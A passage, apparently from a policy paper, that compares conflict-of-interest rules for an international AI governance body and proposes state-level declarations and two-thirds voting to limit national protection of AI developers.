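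| Former employee with shares | Text: must declare jobs from the past four years and shares worth over $5,000. Inference: no vote until he sells | Text: officials should declare and sell industry shares. Inference: must sell before joining | Text: no rule on shares. Inference: full member who need not mention them | Text: may join, but must declare jobs from the past five years and shares worth over €10,000. Inference: the Commission keeps him out of the vote |
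| Delegate on loan from the developer | Text: government delegates complete no declaration form. Inference: may speak and vote for the state, but would have to declare the salary to serve as an expert | Text: states should not send industry employees; the individual form is optional. Inference: the state could send him anyway | Text: states may nominate panel members, who act in a personal capacity. Inference: full member, perhaps listed only as the state's nominee | Text: nobody employed by an AI provider may join. Inference: barred, because the loan does not end his employment |

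The rules differ most over the employee and the delegate. Both could vote at ICAO, but neither could join the EU panel. At WHO and the tobacco conference, the delegate could take part more easily than the employee, even though the same company pays them both. An AI body that copied WHO's rules for experts but did not ask who pays delegates could still admit delegates paid by a company.

Under the safeguards recommended here, the employee would be a witness. The academic would join the committee but could not vote on the threshold until she had another source of computing power. The former employee would join after selling his shares, and the committee would keep him off any work on his old company's products for a few years. The delegate could not sit on the committee, but he could represent his state at a governing meeting, where the list of participants would show the developer's name beside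 his own.

### States that support their own developers

All four candidates have a personal tie that a good form would reveal. A civil servant with no such tie might argue for the same high threshold because her government wants its national AI company to avoid the rule. In Rodwin's terms, she has no conflict of interest, since her job is to represent her state. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that lobbyists in Europe already appeal to national interests to get easier rules for local AI companies. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities have discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. In the United States, President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

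Declarations, recusal and limits on shares cannot address this problem because they apply to individuals. Rules about how the body makes decisions can address part of it. Morse and colleagues' ban on current government employees would keep national delegates off the drafting committee. States would still approve the final report, but changing its text would require the agreement of two-thirds of a 40-state council. A government without that support could only add a footnote of dissent. A few governments would therefore have much less power to delay a decision than they have at the tobacco conference.

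Governments could also declare their own interests. Each state would list its shares in AI developers, the subsidies it pays them and its large contracts with them, and the body would publish the list. When a state proposed a higher threshold, other delegations could then see how much money it had at stake. The body should also publish each proposed change to a draft and name the state that proposed it. Neither measure would deprive the body of expertise, though governments would probably leave military contracts off their lists.

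For decisions about a single model, the body could use evaluators from countries with no stake in the developer, just as a regional organization could investigate a crash for a state that owns the airline. Independent funding would also matter, because evaluators on loan from the developer's home government would have the same divided loyalty as that government's delegates.

These measures all assume that the states with the leading developers take part. Morse and colleagues want such states on their council because excluding them would significantly undermine the panel's credibility. But a state that expects to lose a two-thirds vote on its own companies has a reason to stay away, and the United States voted against even a UN panel that only assesses research. If negotiators offered these states a veto to bring them in, each could use it to protect its own companies. A safer concession would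 be to guarantee them seats and the right to publish a dissent, but no power to block a decision that has two-thirds support.
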